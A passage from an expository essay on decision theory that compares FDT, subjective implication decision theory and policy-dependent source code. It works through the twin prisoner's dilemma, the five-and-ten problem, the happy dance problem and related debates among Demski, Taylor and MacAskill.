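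Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, agrees that the difficulty is serious and would consider it damning if some other theory could avoid it. But CDT also needs someone to supply a graph. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. Demski also argued that CDT needs logical counterfactuals because physics is itself mathematics, but withdrew the argument after a reader answered that in a physical model one can simply change the state at a given moment and calculate what happens next. On coherence, Demski pointed to newer methods that assign probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts. So far, these have produced only a theory closer to EDT. Taylor's subjective implication decision theory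 does not use logical interventions.

### Twins that approximate the theory differently

Soares and Levinstein write that the other player will match the agent's choice because it runs "(a close approximation of)" the agent's algorithm. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022) disputes this. No real agent can carry out the ideal theory's calculations in full. It might estimate expected payoffs from random samples, or use rules of thumb when planning is too hard. Two agents would probably take different shortcuts, so they would run different functions, and their outputs would be two separate logical facts:

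```
              ideal theory's output
               /                 \
  agent's approximation    twin's approximation
             |                    |
      agent's choice         twin's choice
```

Intervening on the agent's approximation deletes the arrow leading into it and does not affect the twin. Defecting therefore yields 1 more than cooperating, as in CDT, so both agents defect and get 1 each.

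The agent could allow for some chance that the two approximations are the same. Let c be the probability that the twin runs exactly the agent's function, and suppose that otherwise the twin cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are:

```
cooperate:  10c + 10(1 − c)q
defect:     1 + 10(1 − c)q
```

Cooperating wins if c is above 0.1. The essay argues that real agents would not reach even thresholds like this one, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference produces a separate function.

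Its remedy is to keep the rest of FDT but condition on the agent's output instead of intervening on it. Suppose each agent follows the ideal theory's recommendation with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The two choices then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each agent expects a payoff of 8.2 conditional on cooperating and 2.8 conditional on defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it would cooperate as long as each agent followed the ideal theory more than about 66% of the time.

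The remedy depends on the agent not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. Once it knows, its own choice gives it no further evidence about its twin's, so it defects. The tickle defence relies on the same screening off. The essay requires that nothing screen off the correlation, but an agent could break that condition by thinking harder about the ideal theory.

Conditioning also brings back EDT's difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a footnote and point out that nobody has formally defined probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent certain that its function returns 5 would again have to divide zero by zero. According to the essay, many people think Troll Bridge favours intervening over conditioning, though the lesson is probably unclear.

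The essay also considers several ways to restore cooperation without conditioning. One is that the agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems, possibly including a simple prisoner's dilemma, and so share a node for those problems, while only approximating the theory in harder ones. The essay replies that a node stands for a whole table of recommendations, so two agents whose lists of easy problems differ by even one entry would have different nodes. This requirement seems too strict, since Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets a function's output for one set of inputs, not a whole table. But those inputs include the agent's own probabilities and graph, so two agents with slightly different beliefs would still have different nodes.

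The agents might also settle on the same approximation without communicating, because each expects the other to find it the natural choice. But the agreement would have to be extremely precise, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to match a weaker one. Similar but unequal approximations would make the choices more correlated, which helps an agent that conditions but not one that intervenes. If the agents instead start from simple principles and improve them over time, small initial differences could leave their choices less correlated, and even conditioning might fail to produce cooperation.

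A more ingenious proposal uses the structure of the graph. Both agents know that their approximations derive from the ideal theory, so each could act as though it were choosing the ideal theory's output. According to the essay, this probably defeats itself. Each agent would imagine that it is the ideal reasoner and its twin is an imitator. An imitator that believes it is playing against another ideal reasoner will cooperate. Each agent would therefore treat its twin's cooperation as settled and defect to gain an extra 1.

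One reader thought that the objection takes logical nodes too seriously. People add these nodes to a causal model to predict what follows from their decisions, and may choose them differently for different purposes. On this view, two similar approximations can share a node if that gives a useful model. Sharing a node would restore cooperation, but FDT's recommendation would then depend on a modelling choice that the theory doesn't explain how to make.

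### Whether two machines compute the same function

MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where the first doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes a different function, the negative of each answer. If people in the other country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how one reads the simulation's output, so FDT's recommendation does too.

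A reader replied in the discussion of the critique that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. It does not matter whether they count as "the same". If a simulation writes its answers in French, one can match each French answer to an English one and compare the results. In the twin problem, the payoff depends on whether the other machine cooperates, and this gives a reason to prefer one reading over another.

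MacAskill had already objected to replies of this kind because most accounts of physical computation allow too many physical systems to correspond to the same function. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's function, supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. Demski agreed that a good account must rule this out, and called it one of the main obstacles to a satisfying theory.

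Demski gave two further answers. The first is that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. FDT would then tell an agent what to do given its own model of what depends on what. The second is that anyone who thinks a mind's experiences depend on the computations it performs already needs facts about which physical processes perform which computations. This second answer will not persuade people who reject that view of the mind.

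The objection is weaker for exact twins than for predictors or approximations. Two copies of one program on identical hardware go through the same physical steps, so they compute the same function under any interpretation applied to both machines.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations can change implausibly abruptly. If a process that merely correlates with the agent's choice gradually became more like a simulation of the agent, at some point a tiny physical change would reverse the recommendation. Defenders reply that choices often change abruptly when the quantities behind them change smoothly, as when a traveller switches hotels after a small price rise. The calculation with c fits this reply, because the advantage of cooperating, 10c − 1, rises steadily with c, and only the choice changes suddenly, at c = 0.1. But c is the agent's probability that the twin runs the same function,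 and if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether it does, it is unclear what c would measure.

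## Reasoning from what one's own action implies: subjective implication decision theory

An agent following subjective implication decision theory (SIDT) uses its own beliefs to work out what each possible action implies, then takes the action that implies the highest reward. Unlike an FDT agent, it does not have to suppose that a fixed computation returned something it does not return. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, derived the theory from critical agentialism, a view of how an agent can regard its choices as free while believing that it runs on a computer.

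### Beliefs that an agent can test

Critical agentialism treats an agent's observations and actions as basic, meaning it does not explain them in terms of anything else. It treats everything else the agent believes as a conjecture, which the agent should give up if it is incoherent or conflicts with what the agent observes. Taylor took this attitude from Karl Popper's philosophy of science and added that a belief gets its precise meaning from what the agent could do to falsify it.

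Taylor begins with the agent, defines consequences by what it can do and observe, and defines physical laws by their consequences. Proponents of most decision theories work in the opposite order. They use physics to say what an action would lead to, and then define an agent as something that picks actions for their consequences. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025), a defence of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, treats an agent as a physical system subject to the same laws as any other.

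An agent that believes "I will take the five" can make the statement false by taking the ten, so it cannot hold as a law for that agent. The same is true of "I will take action f()", where f is a function that the agent can compute before acting, because the agent can work out f() and do something else. Taylor needs only the narrow conclusion that an agent can't treat a known prediction of its own action as a law. One reader correctly objected that the argument doesn't refute determinism, since determinists say that some function fixes the action, not that the agent knows which.

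"If I take the ten, I will observe a reward of 10" is different because the agent can test it by taking the ten but can't make it false just by deciding to. The agent can also have a testable belief about both bills at once. If "the ten yields 10 and the five yields 5" is false, at least one half is false, and the agent could discover this by taking the bill which that half describes. Its beliefs about the bill it doesn't take therefore have a clear meaning, as long as it could have taken that bill.

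Taylor treats causal laws in the same way. An agent can test "if the match is struck, it will light" if it can strike the match, but not if the match is out of reach. This is close to Pearl's account of causation, which also relies on what happens when someone intervenes.

### Running on a computer

The agent may also believe that it is software. Let C be a computer with a sensor for input and a motor for output, which keeps a record of its past states that the agent can look up. Taylor defines the hypothesis "I effectively run on C" by what would refute it. It is false if the agent could adopt some policy under which, at some time, either of these happens:

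- The agent observes one thing and C's input is another.
- The agent takes one action and C's output is another.

The hypothesis therefore holds only if the agent's observations and actions match C's under every policy the agent might adopt. Taylor includes the word "effectively" because running on a computer may involve more than such a match. An agent can also effectively run on several computers at once, since matching one does not stop it from matching another.

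Taylor argues that the agent cannot refute this hypothesis at will by simulating C and then doing the opposite. To learn what C does at step t, the agent has to simulate C for t steps, and by the time it finishes, step t has passed and it has already acted.

If a much faster computer ran a copy of C and showed the agent the result in advance, that result would be part of C's input, so C's output might depend on it. The faster computer would therefore need C's response to the prediction before it could produce the prediction. If the agent always does the opposite of the prediction it sees, no prediction shown to it can be correct. Taylor concludes that free choice is compatible with perfect prediction as long as the agent never sees predictions of its own future actions.

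This argument shows only that the agent cannot learn its action in time by simulation. A program can sometimes prove what it will do without running itself. Demski and Garrabrant's agent can do this with Löb's theorem, and the same possibility is also a problem for SIDT.

### The two derivations

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes that it effectively runs on C and that C controls which bill it picks up. It reasons as follows:

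1. If I choose the ten at time t, C outputs "take the ten" at time t.
2. If C outputs "take the ten" at time t, I will be holding the ten-dollar bill at some point between t and t + k, where k is the longest that picking up a bill can take.
3. If I pick up the ten-dollar bill, I get a reward of 10.
4. So if I choose the ten, I get 10.

The same steps show that choosing the five yields 5, so the agent takes the ten.

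In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin runs on a second computer, C'. The agent reasons as follows:

1. If I cooperate, C cooperates. If I defect, C defects.
2. C' starts in the same state as C and changes state by the same rules.
3. C and C' receive the same inputs until the rewards arrive.
4. So C' does whatever C does.
5. So if I cooperate, C and C' both cooperate, and I get 10.
6. If I defect, C and C' both defect, and I get 1.

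The agent cooperates. The twins' rewards could differ, but they arrive too late to affect the choice.

These steps do not depend on which function the two machines compute, so MacAskill's objection does not apply to them. SIDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent believes that the opaque box contains the million if and only if it will take that box alone.

### What each theory holds fixed

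SIDT differs from CDT in step 4. A CDT agent considers an intervention on C's output, and because C' is a separate physical object, the intervention does not change C'. An SIDT agent instead considers "my action" and draws whatever conclusions its beliefs support.

| Theory | What the agent considers | What it concludes about C' |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Something sets C's output to "defect" | C' is unaffected |
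| FDT | The shared function returns "defect" | C' defects |
| SIDT | I defect | C' defects |

Taylor's account allows actual interventions on C. At an earlier time, the agent could attach a circuit that overwrites C's output at time t. Its choice at t would then have no effect on C's output, so at that moment it would no longer effectively run on C. The dominance argument fits this situation well, since a C rewired to defect would get 11 against a C' that cooperated. But the agent can't be the only one to attach a circuit, because C' goes through the same steps and would attach one too.

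FDT and SIDT reach the same conclusion about C' for different reasons. Taylor thinks it is unclear what intervening on a logical fact means, and traces the idea to the belief that an agent is identical to a computation, which would make its action a logical fact. In critical agentialism, the agent runs on a computer that implements a computation, but the agent is not that computation, so it doesn't have to suppose that the computation has a different result.

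A causal decision theorist would not be convinced. They can accept that if the agent defects, C' defects, and still hold that if the agent in fact cooperates, C' would have cooperated even if the agent had defected. On their view, the agent should ask what C' would have done, and SIDT doesn't answer that. Taylor replies that this question has no answer.

### No fact about the untaken action

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before acting, the agent does not know what it will do, so from its own point of view several actions are possible. It needs only material conditionals to compare them.

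Taylor explains the distinction with a standard pair of sentences about Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if another assassin was ready to act. The first sentence is about what to conclude if one turns out to be wrong about Oswald. The second is a counterfactual, a kind of sentence that a nonrealist does not use.

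Suppose a robot reads its own source code and then takes action X. When it later simulates the code, the code outputs X. Yet the robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. Making sense of that memory seems to require a logical counterfactual in which the code outputs Y. A nonrealist says that the robot was merely uncertain about the code's output when it acted, and is no longer uncertain because it has had more time to compute.

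The conditionals that guide the choice are therefore useful only until the agent knows which action it took, because every conditional about the other action is then vacuously true.

In the twin problem, the nonrealist rejects the claim that a cooperating twin "would have got 11 by defecting". But the same principle rules out a claim that nearly everyone would accept, that someone who took the $5 bill would have got $10 by taking the other one.

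### Knowing the action too soon

On this view, choice depends on the agent's uncertainty about its own action, and the agent may lose that uncertainty before it acts. Taylor later added a note conceding that SIDT is very similar to proof-based UDT and by default has the same problem with spurious counterfactuals.

Suppose the agent becomes certain that it will take the five. It still believes "if I take the ten, I get 10", by the derivation above, but its beliefs now also imply "if I take the ten, I get nothing". Under SIDT, the agent should take the action that implies the highest reward, but SIDT doesn't specify what to do when one action implies every reward. If the agent acts on the first implication it finds, it may take the five and confirm its belief. If it looks for the highest reward that each action implies, it finds that the ten implies an unlimited reward and takes it. The second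 reading works much like Benson-Tilsen's search that starts at infinity, so it amounts to a chicken rule.

Taylor's remedy is the chicken rule, which fits critical agentialism surprisingly well. The argument against "I will take the five" as a law was that the agent could always falsify it, and under the chicken rule the agent always would. But the theory now relies on the rule, rather than on the timing argument, to keep the agent from knowing its action before taking it. If the agent really could not know its action in advance, it would not need the rule.

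SIDT also shares the chicken rule's main weakness, the Troll Bridge problem. When Demski raised it as an objection, Taylor agreed that it is a problem for chicken rules and that counterfactual nonrealism probably requires such a rule.

### Implication and conditional probability

Taylor originally listed EDT among the theories that give different answers from SIDT, but changed the text after a reader pointed out that the two gave the same answer on every problem discussed. Under both theories, the agent also pays in XOR blackmail, which has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's problem about the stock-trading agent and the researcher.

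When the agent is certain of its conditionals, the agreement between SIDT and EDT is easy to explain. If it is certain that "if I cooperate, I get 10", it gives probability zero to cooperating and not getting 10. If cooperating has positive probability, the probability of getting 10 conditional on cooperating is therefore 1, so SIDT and EDT assign the same payoff to cooperating.

They come apart when the agent is uncertain. The probability of a material conditional is:

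```
P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A) × P(not B | A)
```

The probability of the material conditional "if A, then B" is close to 1 whenever A is unlikely. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem gives itself a 1% chance of taking the ten and is sure that the ten pays 10. The probability of getting nothing, conditional on taking the ten, is 0. But the material conditional "if I take the ten, I get nothing" has a probability of 0.99, because the agent probably won't take the ten. An agent that accepted every material conditional with a probability of at least 0.99 would accept this one.

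Taylor acknowledged that SIDT is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. In the parasite problem, if 40% of those who pet the kitten are infected, petting implies neither infection nor health, so SIDT gives no verdict without a rule for weighing the possibilities. If everyone who pets the kitten were infected and nobody else was, petting would imply a utility of 1 − 10 = −9 and abstaining would imply 0, so the agent would abstain, as an EDT agent would. SIDT does not distinguish what an action causes from what it is merely a sign of. It therefore recommends cooperating with C', but it also gives the same counterintuitive advice as EDT about a perfectly reliable symptom.

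Demski thinks a nonrealist would do better to use conditional beliefs than material conditionals, treating conditional probability as basic, as Hájek proposes. But Taylor's *A philosophical kernel* (2025), an essay exploring how much philosophy can do without, describes probabilities conditional on impossible events as a dubious addition made to rescue EDT.

### The happy dance problem

Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits its ideas mainly to Garrabrant, shows what can go wrong when an agent conditions on a material conditional. An agent may or may not receive $1,000. If it does, it can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment would be as bad as losing $100. The agent thinks it will probably dance.

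| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money and a dance | 0.4 | $900 |

Dancing doesn't cause the agent to get the money, so the agent should plan not to dance. Suppose it evaluates each plan before learning whether it gets the money, and represents the plan to dance as the material conditional "if I get the money, I dance." Conditioning on this rules out only the outcome in the second row. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.9, so the chance of money and a dance rises to 0.4/0.9 and the expected value is $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out only the third row. The chance of money without a dance is then 0.1/0.6, and the expected value is about $167.

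The agent therefore plans to dance. Both conditionals are automatically true when there is no money, so conditioning on either removes only outcomes in which the agent is paid. Conditioning on the plan not to dance removes more of these outcomes, so the agent treats that plan as stronger evidence that there is no money.

Taylor replied that an SIDT agent would not make this mistake, because it learns that it has the money before it considers dancing. Dancing is then worth $900 and not dancing $1,000, so it doesn't dance. Demski agreed that the two ways of conditioning are equivalent once the agent has updated on its observation. The problem arises only for an updateless agent, which chooses its policy without updating. The five-and-ten and twin problems are unaffected, since neither involves an observation that might have been different. But an SIDT agent that updates first refuses to pay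 in counterfactual mugging, and Taylor wanted a version that would pay.

Specifying what an updateless agent should condition on is harder than it looks. Garrabrant's *Conditioning on Conditionals* (2017) raised this question for EDT. One answer is to set the probability of dancing, given the money, to 1 when evaluating dancing and 0 when evaluating not dancing, while leaving the probability of the money at 0.5. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing $500, so the agent correctly chooses not to dance.

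This method gives the wrong answer in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in its box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the thousand. The policy of leaving the thousand makes the million more likely, but the method holds the probability of the million fixed. Demski points out that the agent could have the same probability distribution in this problem as in the happy dance problem, so no rule that uses only that distribution can give the right answer in both.

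Demski proposes adding facts about what the agent's code does on each possible input. For example, "On seeing the money, the code outputs a dance" can be true even when no money arrives. In the happy dance problem, this fact is independent of whether the agent gets the money, but in the transparent-box problem the two are correlated because the predictor examines the code. The agent now gets both problems right, but Demski concedes that it is unclear where the agent's beliefs about these correlations come from.

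Taylor and Demski disagreed about whether a nonrealist may use such facts. Demski argued that only a realist about counterfactuals would believe that a program has a response to an input it never receives. Taylor answered that this response is an ordinary logical fact, which one can find out by running the program. This seems right as far as it goes, because it doesn't require imagining that the program gives a different output on the same input. Demski accepted that Taylor's answer avoids the problem but still thought that the material conditional was the wrong way to represent a policy.

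One reader questioned the example because a well-designed updateless agent would never dance, so it shouldn't expect to. Demski replied that an updateless agent's fixed starting beliefs about itself aren't guaranteed to be accurate. Even accurate beliefs wouldn't always help. If the agent were certain that it would dance on getting the money, the only outcomes consistent with a plan not to dance would be those without money, worth $0. The agent would therefore plan to dance, and its belief would be correct. If it were certain that it would not dance, it would plan not to, and that belief would also be correct. As in the five-and-ten problem, a bad belief about its own action can lead the agent to take that action.

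### The objection from determinism

Some readers rejected Taylor's starting point. One argued that there are no free choices in a world with perfect predictors, so an agent should ask only which decision it is programmed to make, not which decision to make. *Decisions are not about changing the world* argues in terms of physics that people are automatons who believe they have free choices, and that what they call choosing is really learning which possible world they live in.

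Taylor answered that C never forces the agent to take a different action from the one it tries to take, because the agent's action and C's always match. Whether an event is settled also depends on one's standpoint. Before writing an essay, a person can truly say that whether it will exist is still open, and afterwards that it is settled.

A second reader objected that this is not what determinism means. The reader argued that if the whole future is fixed at every moment, the author's earlier belief was false, however true it felt. Taylor said that even a third-person view is some observer's view from a particular time and place, and that nobody had found a contradiction in the account. The reader thought that avoiding contradiction was not enough to make the account true, and Taylor agreed that it was not a proof.

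SIDT's recommendations are the same whichever of them is right. A determinist can read "if I cooperate, C' cooperates" as "if I turn out to be a cooperator, so does my twin, and I live in a world where I get 10". The agent needs only to be unsure of its action while it deliberates, which determinists can accept. The first reader also worried that agents who believe their actions are undetermined would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. SIDT agents don't, because they believe the contents of the opaque box follow from their choice.

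*Decision theory presupposes free will* (List, 2024) offers independent support for treating choice as basic to decision theory. List argues that the theory's advice makes little sense if only one action is ever possible. The advice is trivial if there is a single option, and if there are several apparent options, it might be to do something the person cannot do, contrary to the principle that "ought implies can". List compares choices to universities and economies, which are real even though they do not appear in the equations of physics.

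This argument supports Taylor only in part. It shows that a decision theory needs more than one option, but not that physics should be defined in terms of agents or that the options are anything more than the agent's uncertainty about itself. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom List quotes, considers free will an illusion but also thinks rational decision-making depends on it.

### Judging a choice from outside

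Counterfactual nonrealism makes it difficult to criticise anyone's choice. Suppose an observer with a powerful computer reads an agent's source code and works out that the agent will take the five. For this observer, every conditional about taking the ten is vacuously true, so the observer can't use these conditionals to show that the agent is making a mistake. After choosing, the agent can't use them to regret its choice either, because it knows what it did.

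Taylor accepted that this is a kind of relativism. Two agents with different knowledge will disagree about which conditionals are informative, so one cannot easily assess the other's decision. One reader saw no serious problem, arguing that whoever knows more is more right. That is true about which bill the agent will take. But additional knowledge also removes the comparison between the bills, so an observer who knows everything about the agent's code is the least able to say what the ten was worth to the agent.

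*A philosophical kernel* suggests judging agents by their record. People's success in business is correlated with how they make decisions, and an observer could compare agents in the five-and-ten and twin problems in the same way. This requires no counterfactuals, but Taylor presents it as a way of predicting who will succeed and warns against assuming that it also works as advice for someone who has to choose. In the parasite problem, for example, people who pet kittens are ill more often, but that is no reason to avoid petting a kitten.

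The observer can also see from the universe program that any program that returns 10 gets $10. This general fact about programs supports the judgement that the agent is running a worse program than it might have been running. To say that the agent itself would have got $10, the observer has to imagine it with different source code, an idea Taylor later developed into an alternative to counterfactual nonrealism.

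## Letting the source code depend on the policy

An observer who says that an agent would have got $10 by taking the ten has to suppose that the agent ran a different program. Taylor then proposed that the agent should suppose the same thing about itself. On this view, an agent's source code depends on its policy. If the agent had acted differently, it would have had different code and would have seen that different code when it inspected itself.

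### The robot that reads its own code

The robot described earlier read that its source code was "A", took action X, and felt that it could have taken action Y. If it imagines a world where A outputs Y, that world is inconsistent, because anyone in it could work out from A's text that A outputs X.

Taylor thinks the robot goes wrong before it reaches the contradiction. Many programs can implement the same policy, but one deterministic program can't implement two. A robot that took Y would therefore have a different policy and different code, perhaps "B", and would have read "B" when it inspected itself. The robot should suppose three things together: its code was B, it read "B", and B output Y. These are false, but they don't contradict one another. (One reader pointed out an exception, in which something interferes with what the robot sees and shows "A" to a robot that runs B.)

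Demski asked why this is better than keeping the code fixed and imagining that it ran differently. Taylor answered that an agent can follow the consequences of a consistent supposition as far as it likes, but an agent that supposes something impossible has to stop before it reaches the contradiction. In the discussion *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Taylor illustrates the danger with a demon that destroys the universe if anything violates the laws of physics. Nothing ever does, so the demon shouldn't affect anyone's choices. But a CDT agent evaluates an act by imagining a physically impossible intervention, so it may conclude that the act would end the universe.

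### Two bills and a different program

Suppose an agent with code A has proved that A outputs 5. A proof-based agent could infer "if I take the ten, I get nothing", because in its reasoning "I take the ten" means "A outputs 10", which it has proved false. An agent that accepts policy-dependent source code doesn't make this inference, because if it took the ten, it would be running different code, B, and a proof about A doesn't establish what B outputs or earns. It can work out that B would get 10, so it takes the ten. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

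But the universe program's text calls A, so when the agent supposes that it runs B, it must also suppose that the universe program calls B and pays by the same rule. That assumption is natural, but it doesn't follow from the change of code. Taylor also left open whether such an agent would cross the Troll Bridge, since a troll could punish a crude way of choosing B, such as adding a special case to A.

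### Whether the twin's code changes too

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent needs to know whether its twin would also have run B, which depends on how the agent would have come to run B. Taylor says that an agent that reads "B" should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, so supposing that it runs B has implications for the past. If the programmers wrote one program and copied it onto both machines, writing B instead would have put B on both. Cooperating then yields 10 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

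But the agent could instead suppose that someone altered its machine after the program was copied. The twin would still run A, and defecting would yield 1 more than cooperating. One reader suggested a general method from Pearl's account of counterfactuals, in which the alternative program is like A except that it returns Y in the situation at hand. Taylor accepted this as a version of the proposal that changes the code as little as possible. The method doesn't settle the twin problem, because the programmers could have made the same edit before or after copying the program.

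Let r be the probability that the change of code was made before the copying. The calculation is then the same as for an FDT agent that is unsure whether its twin runs the same function, with r in place of c. Cooperating is better if r is above 0.1, even if the change probably came after the copying. The case is harder if someone else wrote the twin independently. The twin may compute the same function as the agent, but the two programs have no common origin, so supposing that the agent's code had been different gives no reason to suppose that the twin's had been different too. An FDT agent treats the two outputs as one node, but an agent with policy-dependent code would need some further reason to suppose that both programmers had written something else.

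### Observations that depend on later choices

In most models of an agent acting over time, what the agent observes at a given step depends only on what it did at earlier steps. Taylor calls this linear interactive causality. Policy-dependent source code violates it, because what the robot reads about itself early depends on what it is disposed to do later. Taylor concedes that this makes problems harder to analyse, and suggests looking for simpler classes of problem where the usual assumption is safe to make.

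Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, what the agent sees depends on a prediction of how it will respond. Taylor agreed with a reader that learning "my source code is A" is much like learning "a predictor expects me to do whatever A outputs". The proposal therefore fits best with UDT, in which the agent chooses a whole policy as if it had not yet observed anything.

Demski objected that an agent that also ignores what it has learned about logic has no reason to trust its beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour. The agent has to work this out by reasoning, because good starting beliefs are not enough. Taylor replied that the agent should update on logical facts but not on observations. Demski accepted that this made sense but was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

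If the programmers had written B, something must have led them to write it, and something must have led to that. Taylor expects this chain of causes to end in different initial conditions, different laws of physics, different random events or a different location for the agent. Philosophers face a similar choice about people in a deterministic world. According to *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, many think CDT is in trouble unless it can keep two claims: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Gallow (2023) argues that CDT can keep both, but the essay expresses doubt about this. Taylor allows either the laws or the initial conditions to differ, but doesn't say how an agent should decide between them.

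The proposal also leaves program B unspecified. Infinitely many programs take the ten. Some compare the two bills, some always pick the larger number, and some take the ten only on certain days. Taylor agreed with a reader that the choice of program is underdetermined. The choice makes no difference in most decision problems, and in others the agent can consider a whole family of programs, but Taylor accepted that a theoretical difficulty remains.

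### The repeated five-and-ten problem

Demski's main objection is that the choice of B can matter even in a very simple problem. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which always pays 10, and a right path, which pays 5. After many such choices, its actual program goes left. To evaluate going right, the agent has to suppose that it runs a program that goes right despite that history.

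The most likely world containing such a program may differ from the real one in other ways. Perhaps programs that fail this test come mostly from worlds where the test almost never occurs and going right usually pays 100. The agent can go wrong even if it thinks such high payoffs are rare. If going right pays 100 in 10% of the worlds with a right-going program and 5 in the rest, its expected payoff is (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 5) = 14.5, so the agent goes right and gets 5.

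Taylor's first answer was that logical counterfactuals are no less strange, since they require supposing that a program known to maximise its payoff goes right when left is obviously better. If the agent goes right, the more reasonable explanation is that it isn't a pure maximiser. An agent that intends to go right on its hundredth turn should therefore expect to discover that its code is not that of a pure maximiser.

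Demski thought this missed the point that an imperfect maximiser's world might look very different from the real one, and that whether it is better or worse has little to do with the present decision. To illustrate this, Demski imagined a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right if it has played at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If these programs come from worlds with widely varying payoffs, and about a tenth of those worlds are far better than the real one, then by about N = 10, one of the programs probably comes from a far better world.

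The agent would like to turn out to be the lucky program, which goes right whenever its share of right turns falls to a tenth. Going left at that point would prove that the agent isn't the lucky program, so the agent goes right until its share is back above a tenth. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, and averages about 9.5 a turn instead of the 10 it could have had.

Taylor replied by asking what it means for an agent not to be a maximiser. In standard decision theory, an agent's utility function is a summary of its choices: if they are coherent, it is the function they maximise. An agent that is still deliberating can only work with an idea of its utility function, and the policy it settles on may not fit that idea. Suppose its idea, U, gives more value to going left. If it considers going right on the tenth turn, it can explain the choice in three ways:

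- Going right maximises U after all.
- The agent maximises something other than U.
- The agent doesn't maximise anything.

Taylor says that an agent using logical counterfactuals has to accept the first explanation, which is the hardest to imagine. The other two may be odd, but probably less so.

This is a good reason to imagine different code rather than the same code with a different output, but it doesn't answer Demski's objection, which is about the payoffs that come with the different code. An agent that maximises something other than U could still live in a richer world. Taylor acknowledged that the difficulty resembles the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smoking is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it. Similarly, an eccentric choice would be evidence about the process that produced the agent. Taylor therefore expected policy-dependent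 source code to have much in common with EDT, and was unsure of having the right concepts to take the analysis further.

Demski's argument has a gap too. Taylor had not specified a decision procedure, so Demski had to guess how the agent would reason, and admitted that the outcome was far from obvious. The guess depends on programs with exceptions coming from worlds with unusually varied payoffs, and Demski showed only that the proposal doesn't rule this out.

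An agent could evaluate its options by supposing that its own program changes and everything else stays fixed. In the five-and-ten problem, the right path would still yield 5, so the agent would go left. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin's program would also stay fixed, so the agent would defect. To get both problems right, the agent needs a rule for which outside facts change along with its program. FDT also lacks such a rule, so someone has to decide where to draw the arrows in its graph.

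### A model in linear logic

Taylor later moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what an untaken action would have led to, because of a model of the five-and-ten problem in linear logic. Linear logic treats formulas as resources and restricts the usual rules for reusing or discarding them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Linear Logic*, 2006). Taylor's example is a vending machine that turns $1 into either a candy bar or a gumball. Buying the candy bar uses up the dollar, so the buyer can't also buy the gumball.

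In Taylor's model, the agent begins with a resource called Start. The symbol ⊗ means that it gets both things, and Ret(M, x) means that machine M returns x:

```
TakeFive:     Start → End ⊗ $5  ⊗ ITookFive
TakeTen:      Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
MachineFive:  ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")
MachineTen:   ITookTen  → Ret(M, "Ten")
```

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible. A proof here is also a plan, because using TakeTen in the proof corresponds to taking the ten-dollar bill. The agent can build a proof that yields $5 or one that yields $10, so it chooses the second. Carrying out either plan uses up Start. The agent therefore can't use this logic to state both what happens if it takes the five and what happens if it takes the ten, even though it can compare the two proofs.

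The last two lines of the model express the agent's belief that its source code is M. The agent can use them only after it has acted, when it learns that M returned the same action. If M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, the agent could run M for that many steps, see the answer and do the opposite, which would contradict the model.

Suppose the agent nevertheless becomes certain beforehand that M returns "Five". It can then prove that taking the ten leads to Ret(M, "Ten") and so to a contradiction, from which it can derive any payoff, including $1,000,000. An agent that seeks the highest payoff it can guarantee takes the ten, so its certainty was mistaken. If it worried instead about the worst payoff, which it can also prove, it would take the five and confirm its belief. Taylor says this solution is essentially the same as Benson-Tilsen's, so the model still needs something like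 a chicken rule.

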